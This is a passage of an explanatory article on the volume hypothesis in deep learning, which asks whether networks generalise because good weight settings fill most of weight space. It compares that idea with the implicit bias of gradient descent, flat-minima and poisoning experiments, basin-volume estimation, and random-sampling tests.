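# The volume hypothesis: do neural networks generalise because good solutions fill more of weight space?

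## What the hypothesis claims and what it competes with

The volume hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why large neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. A neural network is a function, for example from images to labels, with many adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Training is a search for a point at which the network gets its training examples right. According to the hypothesis, most such points, measured by volume, also do well on new examples, so almost any method of finding one will work. The better-known explanation is that networks do well on new data because of the usual search method, gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights by a small amount in the direction that reduces the training error fastest.

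The name dates from 2022, when Chiang, Ni and colleagues published *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. The paper reported that networks with randomly guessed weights, kept only if they fit a small training set, did about as well on new examples as networks trained in the usual way. Other authors have since used the name for different claims, and evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

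### The puzzle

Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. A network generalises when both are low. In practice, training reduces the loss, a smoother measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained Inception, an image-recognition network with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes. A network with so many more weights than training examples is overparameterised, meaning that many different settings of its weights fit the data. The trained network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and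 trained the same network with the same procedure. It again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what random guessing would give. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when a method can return only a limited family of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that this guarantee does not cover gradient descent, even if gradient descent reaches only a small part of what the network could represent, because a method confined to a small family could not have fitted the random labels. The usual aids to generalisation do not account for the result either. Without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, Inception's test accuracy on the real labels was already 85.75%,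 far above chance, and adding both raised it only to 89.05%.

Bad solutions exist for correctly labelled data too. A slide in Chiang and colleagues' talk *Loss landscape is all you need* describes a network with over 10,000 weights that can classify its small training set perfectly and still get all 10,000 test examples wrong. Good and bad solutions can therefore fit the training data equally well, so either the network or the training procedure must determine which kind training finds.

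### Volume, and why it differs from a count of functions

Consider a network with ten weights, each either +1 or −1, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Suppose the network computes function A whenever the first two weights take particular values, whatever the other eight are, so 2⁸ = 256 settings give A. Function B needs all ten weights to take particular values, so only one setting gives B. Suppose also that A and B are the only functions that fit the training data, and that only A works on new data.

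A random draw of the ten weights produces A, the function that generalises, 256 times as often as B, which doesn't. Among draws that fit, the share that generalises is therefore 256/257, or 99.6%, whereas counting one good function and one bad might suggest even odds. The advantage comes entirely from the way the network turns weights into functions, its architectural bias, because no search method is involved in favouring A. Whether the functions with many settings in a real network also suit real data is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether those functions are simple.

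Ordinary volume is hard to use for real networks, whose weights are continuous, because it can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, encountered this problem with a set of handwritten digits where several pixel positions are never used. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's answers. Rescaling has a similar effect because, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by some factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the function unchanged.

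The remedy is a prior over weights, a probability distribution from which one draws the weights before seeing any data. The volume of a set of settings is then its probability under the prior, which cannot exceed one. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Scherlis and Belrose considered the distribution that sets a network's weights at the start of training, usually uniform or Gaussian. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) restricted every weight to two values and treated all settings as equally likely, so its volumes are counts of settings, as in the ten-weight example. A statement about volume may therefore hold under one prior and fail under another.

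### Three claims under one name

Authors have used "volume hypothesis" for at least three claims:

- (a) Most of the volume of fitting solutions generalises well.
- (b) Each basin around a good solution is wider than each basin around a bad one, a basin being the connected region around a solution in which the training loss stays below a threshold.
- (c) Training lands in regions of fitting solutions in proportion to their volume.

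Claim (a) has an exact form. Let F be the set of weight settings whose training loss is below a threshold ε, and G the set whose test loss is below a threshold δ. With P for the prior, claim (a) is that

P(G | F) = P(G and F) / P(F) is close to 1.

The hypothesis claims that weights drawn at random from the prior, given that they fit the training data, almost certainly generalise. What this means depends on δ, which sets the standard for generalising. The standard can be absolute, such as 90% test accuracy, or it can be the level that gradient descent reaches on the same task. Experiments mostly use the second, which is harder to meet because random solutions can do far better than chance and still do worse than trained ones.

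This conditional probability, P(G | F), is also the success rate of Guess and Check, which draws weights from the prior until one setting fits. If a single draw fits with probability p = P(F), the procedure stops at draw k with a good solution with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × P(G and F), because the first k − 1 draws must fail to fit and the next must both fit and generalise. Summing over all k gives P(G and F)/p, which equals P(G | F). So claim (a) holds exactly when Guess and Check generalises. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines the hypothesis this way, and Pakman and colleagues adopt the same version, noting that other recent papers do not. Chiang and colleagues worded their version in terms of basins, with good ones occupying larger volumes, but their Guess and Check experiment tests claim (a).

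Claim (b) is close to the older idea that flat minima generalise better. A minimum is flat if one can disturb the weights without raising the loss much. Flatness can greatly affect volume in high dimensions, because a basin twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume. The claims are easy to confuse, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) gives two versions of the hypothesis. In its introduction, the hypothesis is that good minima fill much more of weight space than others, which is (a). In its background section, the hypothesis is that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volumes, which is a weak form of (c), and flatness is a separate assumption.

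Scherlis and Belrose state (c) most clearly. Its strongest form is that training draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of ending at a given setting of the weights depends only on the prior and on the loss there. They think this is probably false for real networks but use it as a guide to intuition. They find a weaker version realistic, in which the chance of ending up in a given low-loss basin matches that basin's share of the prior, but the position within the basin may depend on the optimiser.

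An earlier form of (c) uses a different kind of volume. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, considered the basin of attraction of a minimum, meaning all the starting points from which gradient descent ends there. They trained networks from four different distributions of starting weights. All four led to good solutions, with test accuracy near 99% on handwritten digits and between 79% and 85% on CIFAR-10, and they concluded that the basins of good minima fill almost the whole space. But in this sense of volume, (c) is true by definition, because training starts at a random point and ends at the minimum whose basin contains that point. Saying that good basins dominate therefore only restates the fact that training generalises. An explanation requires an independent way to estimate the size of the basins, and Wu and colleagues looked for one in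 the curvature of the loss.

### Which claims would explain generalisation

Claims (a) and (c) together are enough to explain why trained networks generalise. If training lands in each region of fitting solutions in proportion to its volume, then the probability that a trained network generalises is about P(G | F), which is close to 1 by claim (a). If (c) holds only between basins, the argument also needs the assumption that the optimiser is not biased towards the parts of a basin with high test error, because test error can vary a good deal within a single basin.

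Wider basins don't guarantee that good solutions fill most of the volume, because basins can differ in number as well as in size. In the ten-weight example, we can treat the settings that produce a function as its basin. Suppose that 300 different bad functions fit the data besides A, each from a single setting. A's basin is 256 times as large as any of theirs, so (b) holds. But the bad functions together fill 300 settings and A fills 256, so a randomly chosen setting that fits the data is bad 54% of the time. Fan and colleagues point out that good solutions could also dominate by being numerous, even if each one sits in a small basin. And even where wide basins do give good solutions most of the volume, we can't conclude anything about trained networks from this unless training responds to volume.

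The essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* draws a similar distinction between whether simple functions occupy more of weight space and whether optimisers are more likely to select functions that do. Trained networks generalise on many tasks. If typical fitting solutions on one of those tasks generalise clearly worse than trained ones, claim (a) fails for that task by the comparative standard. Claim (c) fails there too, because training must be reaching something other than a typical fit.

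### The rival account

The rival account is that gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to reach some solutions that fit the training data rather than others, even though the loss has no term that favours them. Alexander and colleagues call this the conventional wisdom. The best-understood case is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum w·x of the inputs x and uses its sign to decide between two classes. Suppose the data are linearly separable, so that at least one weight vector w, and usually infinitely many, classifies every training example correctly. To simplify the notation, we reverse the sign of every input in the negative class, so that "correct" means w·x > 0 for every example.

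The standard logistic loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−w·x)) over the examples. Once w classifies every example correctly, doubling its length lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite w, and gradient descent lengthens w for ever. Only the direction of w affects the classifications, so the question is which direction w tends towards.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The reason is visible in the gradient. Each example pulls w towards itself with a strength of roughly e^(−w·x). If one example has w·x = 10 and another has w·x = 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary come to supply nearly all of the pull, and the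 boundary turns away from them until it can get no further from all of them at once. In the theorem, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. This holds from any starting point, given a small enough step size.

The direction of w converges very slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t while the loss shrinks like 1/t, so the boundary can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly growth in the length of w, with a slow rotation towards the limit. This limit is independent of the starting point only for losses of this kind. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that with losses that have a finite minimum, such as squared error, the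 solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it began.

Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both in the positive class. Every direction strictly between the two axes fits them, a range of 90 degrees. Under a prior that treats all directions alike, a random fitting solution is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, but gradient descent always ends at 45 degrees, a single direction with no volume. Claim (c) is therefore false here in the limit of long training. The theorem doesn't settle whether 45 degrees is a better answer than a random one, because that depends on the true rule behind the data.

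The known results for deep networks are weaker. Later theorems cover some nonlinear networks, but they show only that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and such a point need not be a maximum. Soudry and colleagues nonetheless hold that, in deep learning generally, most global minima of the training loss generalise badly and the optimiser leads to one that generalises well, which amounts to denying (a). They don't specify a measure for "most", and the ten-weight example shows how much the claim depends on that choice.

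Both accounts must also explain why the solutions they favour generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations by implicit bias commonly label the chosen solution "simple" and then assume that simple solutions generalise, although the classical theorems concern families of functions, not individual ones. The volume hypothesis has a similar gap, because the share of weight space a function fills depends on the network and the prior, and one still has to explain why real data should agree with that function. Pakman and colleagues go further and regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias. They argue that volume as a first principle is either tautological or ill-defined, since "generalises well" depends on data outside the training set.

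### The bias of gradient descent is not the noise of mini-batches

In practice, most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Many researchers attribute the good solutions SGD finds to the noise in these estimates. This idea is narrower than the rival account, which includes the maximum-margin theorem for gradient descent on the full training set, where there is no such noise.

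Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested whether the noise is needed. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. SGD with batches of 128 images reached 95.70% test accuracy. With the same settings and all 50,000 images in every step, accuracy fell to 75.42%. They then repaired full-batch training in stages:

| Full-batch training | Test accuracy |
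|---|---|
| Same settings as SGD | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes through the data, gentler changes in step size | 87.36% |
| Plus a cap on the size of each step's gradient | 93.85% |
| Plus a penalty on gradient size and a doubled step size | 95.54% |
| Plus the penalty computed over smaller blocks of images | 95.68% |

Earlier mathematical work motivated the penalty by showing that SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising the loss plus a term of this form. These runs still randomly cropped and flipped the images. Replacing those random changes with a fixed, enlarged dataset removed the remaining randomness from the training steps. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD.

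So the noise is not necessary, but this is not evidence for the volume hypothesis. Every run in the table used gradient descent, which may have its own bias, and the last stages explicitly added part of SGD's bias to the loss. If anything, the drop to 75.42% shows how much the details of the search can matter on a realistic task.

### Where the predictions differ

| Change | If (a) and (c) hold | If gradient descent's bias does the work |
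|---|---|---|
| Replace gradient descent with random draws that fit | Test accuracy stays about the same | Test accuracy falls |
| Replace it with another search method | Little change, unless the new method seeks out rare solutions | Depends on the bias of the new method |
| Change the architecture, keep the training method | Random draws and gradient descent improve or worsen together | Gradient descent can improve while random draws do not |

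Comparisons between optimisers are the easiest of these to run but the hardest to interpret. For *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues trained one network with thirteen methods, eleven of them gradient-based. All thirteen generalised far better than a linear model, and the paper attributes much of this to the shape of the loss. But the gradient methods could share a bias that comes from following gradients, and a gradient-free search that moves step by step from its best solution so far does not sample solutions at random either. Chiang and colleagues ran searches of that kind on larger training sets, and say in their slides that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

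Both sides can offer an explanation for why Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, often generalises somewhat worse than SGD. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods change the implicit bias. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead that these methods partly undo the extra volume that the architecture gives to simple functions.

Random sampling is the cleaner test because it removes the optimiser's bias. If randomly sampled networks that fit the training data do as well as trained ones, generalisation does not require gradient descent's bias, even if it exists. If they do worse, that bias accounts for the difference, though the architecture may still explain any performance above chance in the sampled networks.

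Guess and Check is hard to use on larger training sets because it needs 1/p draws on average, and p, the chance that a random network fits the training set, shrinks as the set grows. Labelling two classes by coin toss would fit 32 examples about once in four billion tries. Random networks can do much better than that, but 32 was still the largest training set on which Chiang and colleagues used the method.

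## Basins around good, bad and better solutions

Random guessing is fast enough only for the smallest training sets, but researchers can estimate the size of the basin around a trained network at more ordinary scales. Several groups have trained networks that fit the same data but generalise differently, and compared their basins. These comparisons test claim (b), that good solutions have wider basins than bad ones, though the groups have often read them as support for (a) or (c) too.

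### Making bad solutions on purpose

Ordinary training almost never ends at a network that fits its training data and then fails on new data, so anyone who wants to study such a network has to make one. Wu and colleagues did this with an attack set, a group of extra examples that all carry wrong labels. They trained on the sum

training loss + γ × loss on the attack set,

where γ sets how much the attack set counts. A network with enough weights can bring both terms close to zero. It then fits the correctly labelled training data, but it has also learned to mislabel other images of the same kind.

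Huang and colleagues used a variant of this method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. Their poisoned loss is

L = (1 − β) × average over the training set of [−log p] + β × average over the poison set of [−log(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of an example. The first term is the usual training loss, which approaches zero as the network becomes confident in the right labels. The second term approaches zero as the network becomes confident that the right labels are wrong. If the network gives the correct label of a poison image a probability of 0.99, that image adds −log 0.01 = 4.6 to the average, while at a probability of 0.01 it adds only 0.01. The poison factor β sets the balance between the terms. Since the poison images come from the same source as the test images, a network that gets them wrong will do badly on the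 test too.

Their main test used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images that can serve as poison. They trained the same ResNet-18 with and without poison, using the same starting weights and settings. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but the one trained without poison reached 97.1% test accuracy and the one trained with it reached 28.2%.

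Huang and colleagues also found bad solutions close to the path of ordinary training. They used the swiss roll, a simple task in which points from two classes form a spiral pattern in the plane. They saved the weights after every tenth pass through the data and started poisoned training from each saved point. Each run reached a nearby solution with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Training without poison ended at 98.5% test accuracy. So we can't explain the success of ordinary training by saying that it starts in a part of weight space without bad solutions.

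### Measuring a basin

Wu and colleagues estimated basin size from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature along one direction. A large eigenvalue means that the loss rises steeply, so the basin is narrow in that direction. They used the sum of the logarithms of the largest eigenvalues as a measure of inverse volume. For small networks, the bad solutions had much larger eigenvalues than the good ones. The full calculation required too much computation for a network with about half a million weights, so they estimated the overall size of the Hessian instead and found the same pattern. Their measure could not rank solutions with similar test accuracy.

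Huang and colleagues measured distances directly. Starting from a trained solution, they

1. drew a random direction φ in weight space;
2. moved the weights along φ until the training loss reached 0.1, and recorded the distance r(φ);
3. repeated this for 3,000 directions;
4. averaged rⁿ over the directions, where n is the number of weights, and multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius one.

In symbols, the volume is

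V = ω_n E[rⁿ], with ω_n = π^(n/2) / Γ(1 + n/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In two dimensions ω₂ = π, and a circular basin of radius r gets its usual area πr². The power n appears because a thin cone of length r has a volume proportional to rⁿ. When we compare two solutions of the same network, ω_n cancels, and only the averages of rⁿ matter.

Huang and colleagues varied the poison factor to produce solutions with a range of test accuracies. Solutions with lower test accuracy had smaller basins on both the swiss roll and SVHN. On SVHN, the basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of bad ones.

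This number is less decisive than it seems, because small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues describe has 269,722 weights, so a basin that is 10% wider than another in every direction has 1.1^269,722 times the volume, or about 10^11,164 times. A gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude corresponds to a difference in width of only about 9%. An error of a few per cent in the radius could change the result by thousands of orders of magnitude.

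The difference in width plausibly comes from how close each network's decision boundary lies to the training points. On the swiss roll, the good network's boundary stays well away from them. In the bad network, many training points sit on small islands of their own class or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, so a slight change to the weights moves the boundary enough to put some of them on the wrong side.

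To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues designed a problem whose natural solution is narrow. They placed red and blue points in rings that a circle could separate. When the gap between the rings was wide, training consistently found the circle. When they made the gap very small, two networks with different random seeds instead drew boundaries around individual red points, keeping a larger distance from the more numerous blue ones. The circle would still have fitted the data but passed very close to many points.

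This suggests that training avoids narrow solutions, as we would expect if claim (c) were true. But the rival account could also explain it, because the best-understood bias of gradient descent is also towards boundaries far from the training points. A random-sampling experiment on the same rings could tell the two accounts apart.

### Better solutions can have smaller basins

Poisoning experiments compare good solutions with bad ones. Fan and colleagues compared good solutions with better ones, which they obtained by training on more correctly labelled data. Suppose we train one network on 60 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST training set and another on all 60,000. Both networks fit the 60 digits, so we can measure both basins using the loss on those digits alone. If solutions that generalise better have larger basins, the network trained on 60,000 digits should have the larger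 one.

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on more data had by far the best test accuracy, but their minima were sharper and had smaller basins. On MNIST, the weights of the small-data network could also move further in most random directions before the loss reached the threshold.

The experiments covered four image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images), the swiss roll, and arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to zero at 97. Each volume estimate used 500 random directions and about 50,000 evaluations of the network over the dataset. The loss threshold was 0.1, or 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are much smaller. Fan and colleagues varied the starting weights and the choice of training examples.

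On the image tasks, the network trained on a given amount of data had a larger basin, on that data's loss, than any network trained on more. As the dataset grew, these basins shrank according to a power law that held over three orders of magnitude:

r_max ∝ D^α,

where D is the number of training examples, r_max is the largest radius found, and α is a negative constant. Since log V is roughly n log r_max, the volume shrinks roughly as D^(αn).

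| Task and network | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | With all the data | α | Fall in radius for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | −0.18 | 34% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | −0.09 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | −0.34 | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | −0.23 | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 88.2% | −0.37 | 58% |

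The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a 34% fall in radius reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. Convolutional networks, whose structure suits images, generalised better from the same data, and their basins shrank more slowly. The exact values of α are not very reliable. Lowering the loss threshold to 0.01 changed the MNIST value from −0.18 to −0.26, and leaving out a normalisation step changed it to −0.09.

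Fan and colleagues use these results to explain why training on 60 digits never produces a network with 97.7% accuracy. Such a network exists and fits the 60 digits, but its basin is tiny compared with those of worse networks. Adding data makes the large basins shrink or disappear, because the networks in them get the new examples wrong. A solution whose basin was relatively small can then have the largest one left.

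This refutes claim (b) as a general rule, because one solution can generalise far better than another and still have a much smaller basin. It does not refute claim (a) by the comparative standard, under which random solutions need only do as well as gradient descent on the same data. Both might reach about 67% from 60 digits.

Some of the gap that Huang and colleagues measured in the poisoning experiments may come from the extra data rather than from bad generalisation. A poisoned network must fit the poison set as well as the training set, and Fan and colleagues found that networks that fit extra data have smaller basins even when the labels are right. Wrong labels do seem to have an additional effect, since mislabelled data shrank basins more than the same amount of correctly labelled data. Adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set produced noticeably smaller basins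 on MNIST and in most CIFAR-10 runs.

The swiss roll and modular arithmetic were exceptions. With enough training data, the solution that training found no longer had the largest basin, and some solutions from larger datasets had bigger ones. The power law also disappeared. Differences between random seeds were about as large as differences between dataset sizes, so the ordering is less certain than on the image tasks. Fan and colleagues suggest that training may reach the smaller basins because there are many of them.

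Networks trained on modular arithmetic also show grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and only much later starts to do well on new data. Fan and colleagues trained on 33% of all possible sums and extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes. The extra training moved the network from a wide, poor solution to a narrow, good one. Test accuracy rose sharply while the training loss hardly changed, and the basin shrank steadily throughout, including during the long period when test accuracy was flat.

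### What remains of the flat-minima hypothesis

The idea that flat minima generalise better dates from 1997, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error. They argued that because small changes to the weights in such a region barely affect the error, one can store the weights with fewer digits, and that a network with a shorter description length should be less prone to overfitting.

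There is still good evidence for this idea when the dataset is fixed. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network by lowering the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of its current weights. Fan and colleagues found that it produced larger basins and modestly better test accuracy than their standard optimiser, and that training with smaller batches had the same effects. Across dataset sizes, though, larger basins went with worse test accuracy. Flatness may therefore help to choose between two networks trained on the same data, but it can't explain why more data helps, and searching for flat solutions would lead away from the best ones they found.

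Mathematical results show that the choice of network matters too. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied a task where each input is a list of +1s and −1s and the correct answer is the product of the first two entries. They measured sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For a two-layer network without bias terms (constants added to the input of each hidden unit), they proved that the flattest solutions that fit the training data all generalise, provided there are somewhat more training examples than entries in each list.

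Adding bias terms to the first layer breaks this guarantee. The network can then fit each training example with a separate hidden unit that responds only to that example. This lookup table outputs zero on every unseen input. No solution that fits the training data is flatter, but an equally flat one uses only four active hidden units and gets every input right. In experiments on this network, sharpness-aware training failed to generalise. A third network, with a simplified form of layer normalisation, also has flat solutions that fail, but the same training method found one that generalises. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method must do something besides reduce sharpness.

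With logistic loss, a solution can be flat without generalising. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) constructs arbitrarily flat solutions for any choice of labels, including meaningless ones, in networks with a single input number. The network's outputs can be so large that the training loss is almost zero and small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to these solutions. Under further assumptions, flatness does guarantee generalisation in part of the input range. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports artificial tasks in which both flat and sharp networks generalise perfectly.

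### Rescaling and infinite basins

A more basic objection is that flatness may not be a property of the function a network computes. In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), rescaling the layers can change how flat a solution is without changing its function. ReLUs pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero, so doubling a unit's input doubles its output.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to make good solutions arbitrarily sharp. Dividing the first layer's weights by ten and multiplying the second layer's by ten leaves test accuracy unchanged, but a change of fixed size in the first layer then has ten times the effect, and the curvature of the loss in those directions is a hundred times as large. So for any good solution there is an equally good one whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large eigenvalue.

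Volume has the opposite problem, because every basin has infinite volume. Suppose the first layer has n₁ weights and the second n₂, and a small box of volume v surrounds a solution, with the loss below the threshold throughout the box. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α moves the box and gives it a volume of v × α^(n₁−n₂), without changing the loss inside it. If n₁ is larger than n₂, we can make the volume as large as we like by increasing α, and if it is smaller, by decreasing α. If the two are equal, the volume stays at v, but a large enough α moves the box clear of its old position, and repeating the move gives infinitely many separate boxes of the same volume. They all belong to one basin, because gradual rescaling connects them without changing the loss. Dinh and colleagues conclude that this measure makes all minima equally flat.

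Huang's and Fan's estimates are finite because they count only points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the basin. The rescaled copies lie along curves, and a straight line soon leaves the curved valley. Fan and colleagues worked out a case with two weights, where only the product of the weights affects the output. The area reachable by straight lines was the same from every rescaled copy of the solution, but they do not know whether this holds in higher dimensions.

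Another remedy is filter normalisation, which scales each random direction to match the size of the network's weights, so that a network with large weights receives proportionally large disturbances. Fan and colleagues used it in most of their experiments, and their MNIST results showed the same pattern without it, with more variation between runs. But filter normalisation measures each basin in units that depend on the solution at its centre. In a network with 269,722 weights, making those units 9% larger changes the volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude. The normalised figures are therefore useful as measures of relative flatness, but their ratio is not the ratio of two probabilities under a common prior. Measuring volume under the prior itself avoids this problem.

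*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes a flatness measure designed to answer Dinh and colleagues' criticism, and bounds the gap between training and test performance. The bound contains the square of the dimension, and the paper leaves tightening it to future work.

### What random directions miss

Even if we set rescaling aside, the average of rⁿ is very hard to estimate. Suppose one of 3,000 directions has a radius of 1.01 and the rest have a radius of 1. With 269,722 weights, that one direction contributes about 10^1,165 times as much as any of the others, so the average depends almost entirely on the largest radius. Scherlis and Belrose saw this in an image network of 3.4 million weights, where one outlying direction determined the simple estimate for the unpoisoned version.

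Most samples also give far too small a radius. For example, a basin shaped like a stretched ball, with a half-width of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the rest, has the same volume as a round ball whose radius is the geometric mean, √(1 × 100) = 10. But a random direction in high dimensions mixes all the axes, and the short, steep ones limit the radius to about 1.4 in almost every direction. With 269,722 weights, the estimated volume is then too small by about 229,000 orders of magnitude, far more than the gap between good and bad basins on SVHN. The estimator would be right on average over infinitely many samples, but only because of directions too rare to be drawn in practice. Scherlis and Belrose calculate that for real networks the simple estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too low.

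Fan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but reply that the differences between basins are larger than the errors. They report the same trends with 50 directions as with 500, and with different loss thresholds. This shows that the estimates are repeatable but not that they are accurate, since 500 samples miss the same rare directions as 50. If two basins differ in shape as well as size, the errors may not cancel. The poisoning result has stronger support, because Scherlis and Belrose also found smaller volumes for poisoned networks using an improved estimator that samples flat directions more often. Fan and colleagues' comparison across dataset sizes still depends on the simple estimator.

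The estimates also leave out every part of the basin that a straight line from the centre can't reach without leaving the basin, and in high dimensions that can be nearly all of it. Even simple shapes have most of their volume far from the centre in high dimensions. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) gives the example of a cube. If its faces are at distance 1 from the centre, its corners in d dimensions are at distance √d, and most of the volume is in the corners.

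Rings of coupled oscillators are a more extreme case that allows exact proofs. Each oscillator pulls its two neighbours towards its own phase, and the ring settles into one of many stable patterns. These patterns differ in q, the number of full turns the phase makes around the ring. The basins here are basins of attraction. *Basins with tentacles* (Zhang and Strogatz, 2021) found numerically that most of a basin's volume lies in long, thin extensions far from the pattern. A straight line that leaves the basin can enter it again further on.

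*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proved this for a family of such systems. For a ring of 10,000 oscillators, its limiting formulas put a typical point of the basin about 181 from the stable pattern, while a random straight line from the pattern first leaves the basin at about 52. As the ring grows, the share of the basin's volume that lies near the pattern shrinks towards zero. Local measurements had also given the wrong relative sizes for the basins. An earlier group sampled only near the patterns and concluded that basin size falls exponentially with q, but it falls exponentially with q².

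Wu and colleagues used the curvature at a minimum to estimate the size of its basin of attraction. Groisman shows, for rings of oscillators, that such local estimates can fail even when a system follows the gradient of a smooth-looking energy. Neural networks need not behave like these rings, and a low-loss region is not the same thing as a basin of attraction.

### Why single basins cannot establish claim (a)

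Even if all these measurements were exact, we still wouldn't know what a typical fitting solution is like, because many small bad basins can together take up more space than a large good one, as in the ten-weight example. If good basins are 10^10,000 times as large, bad solutions still fill most of the space when there are more than 10^10,000 bad basins for each good one. There are already 10^10,000 ways to assign ten labels to 10,000 images, and almost all of them are wrong on most of the images. The extra SVHN set has 531,000 images, which allow far more labellings. Nobody knows how many of these wrong labellings a ResNet-18 can produce while fitting the training set, or how many separate basins they would occupy.

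The experiments can't show how many good and bad solutions there are, because they don't sample at random from the solutions that fit the training data. They find good solutions by gradient descent on the ordinary loss and bad ones by gradient descent on a poisoned loss. Training on the poisoned loss also pushes the network to get as many held-out images wrong as possible. A typical bad solution might instead perform at chance on new images, and its basin could be larger or smaller than a poisoned network's.

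Fan and colleagues explain their exceptions in modular arithmetic by saying that many small basins can together fill more of weight space than a few large ones. The same reasoning weakens the case for the hypothesis on SVHN, where many small bad basins could together fill more of the space than the large good ones.

Testing claim (a) requires estimating the total volume of good solutions, not the size of any one basin. Researchers can either sample at random from the solutions that fit the training data or, as Pakman and colleagues did, measure the density of states. This is the volume of weight settings at each combination of training and test performance.

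## Drawing weights at random until they fit

Chiang and colleagues' Guess and Check experiment was the first direct test of claim (a). It draws each set of weights at random, independently of the failed attempts before it, so it can't drift towards one kind of solution.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also uses this procedure because SGD might favour some parts of the set of solutions over others. It tests a theorem about random solutions on 1,000 networks drawn this way, each with a training loss below 0.01.

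### The original experiment

Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, an early design for recognising handwritten digits, and drew each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1. Each task was to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. They compared the sampled networks with LeNets trained by SGD and with linear models.

The comparison needed a measure of how well each network fitted its data, since all of them had zero training error. The training loss is the obvious candidate, but it has a flaw in ReLU networks. For an image x, let g(x) be the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the wrong one. The network is right when g(x) is positive, and the loss on that image is

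log(1 + e^(−g(x))).

As with linear classifiers, larger weights can lower this loss without changing any classification. If we ignore bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by five raises an image's g from 2 to 10 and lowers its loss from 0.127 to 0.00005. Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each layer's weights by their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) before calculating the loss. They did this for both sampled and trained networks.

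They then sorted the networks into bins by normalised loss and compared test accuracy within each bin. This mattered, according to their slides, because most sampled networks had fairly high losses, and SGD would have performed "much much better" without the bins.

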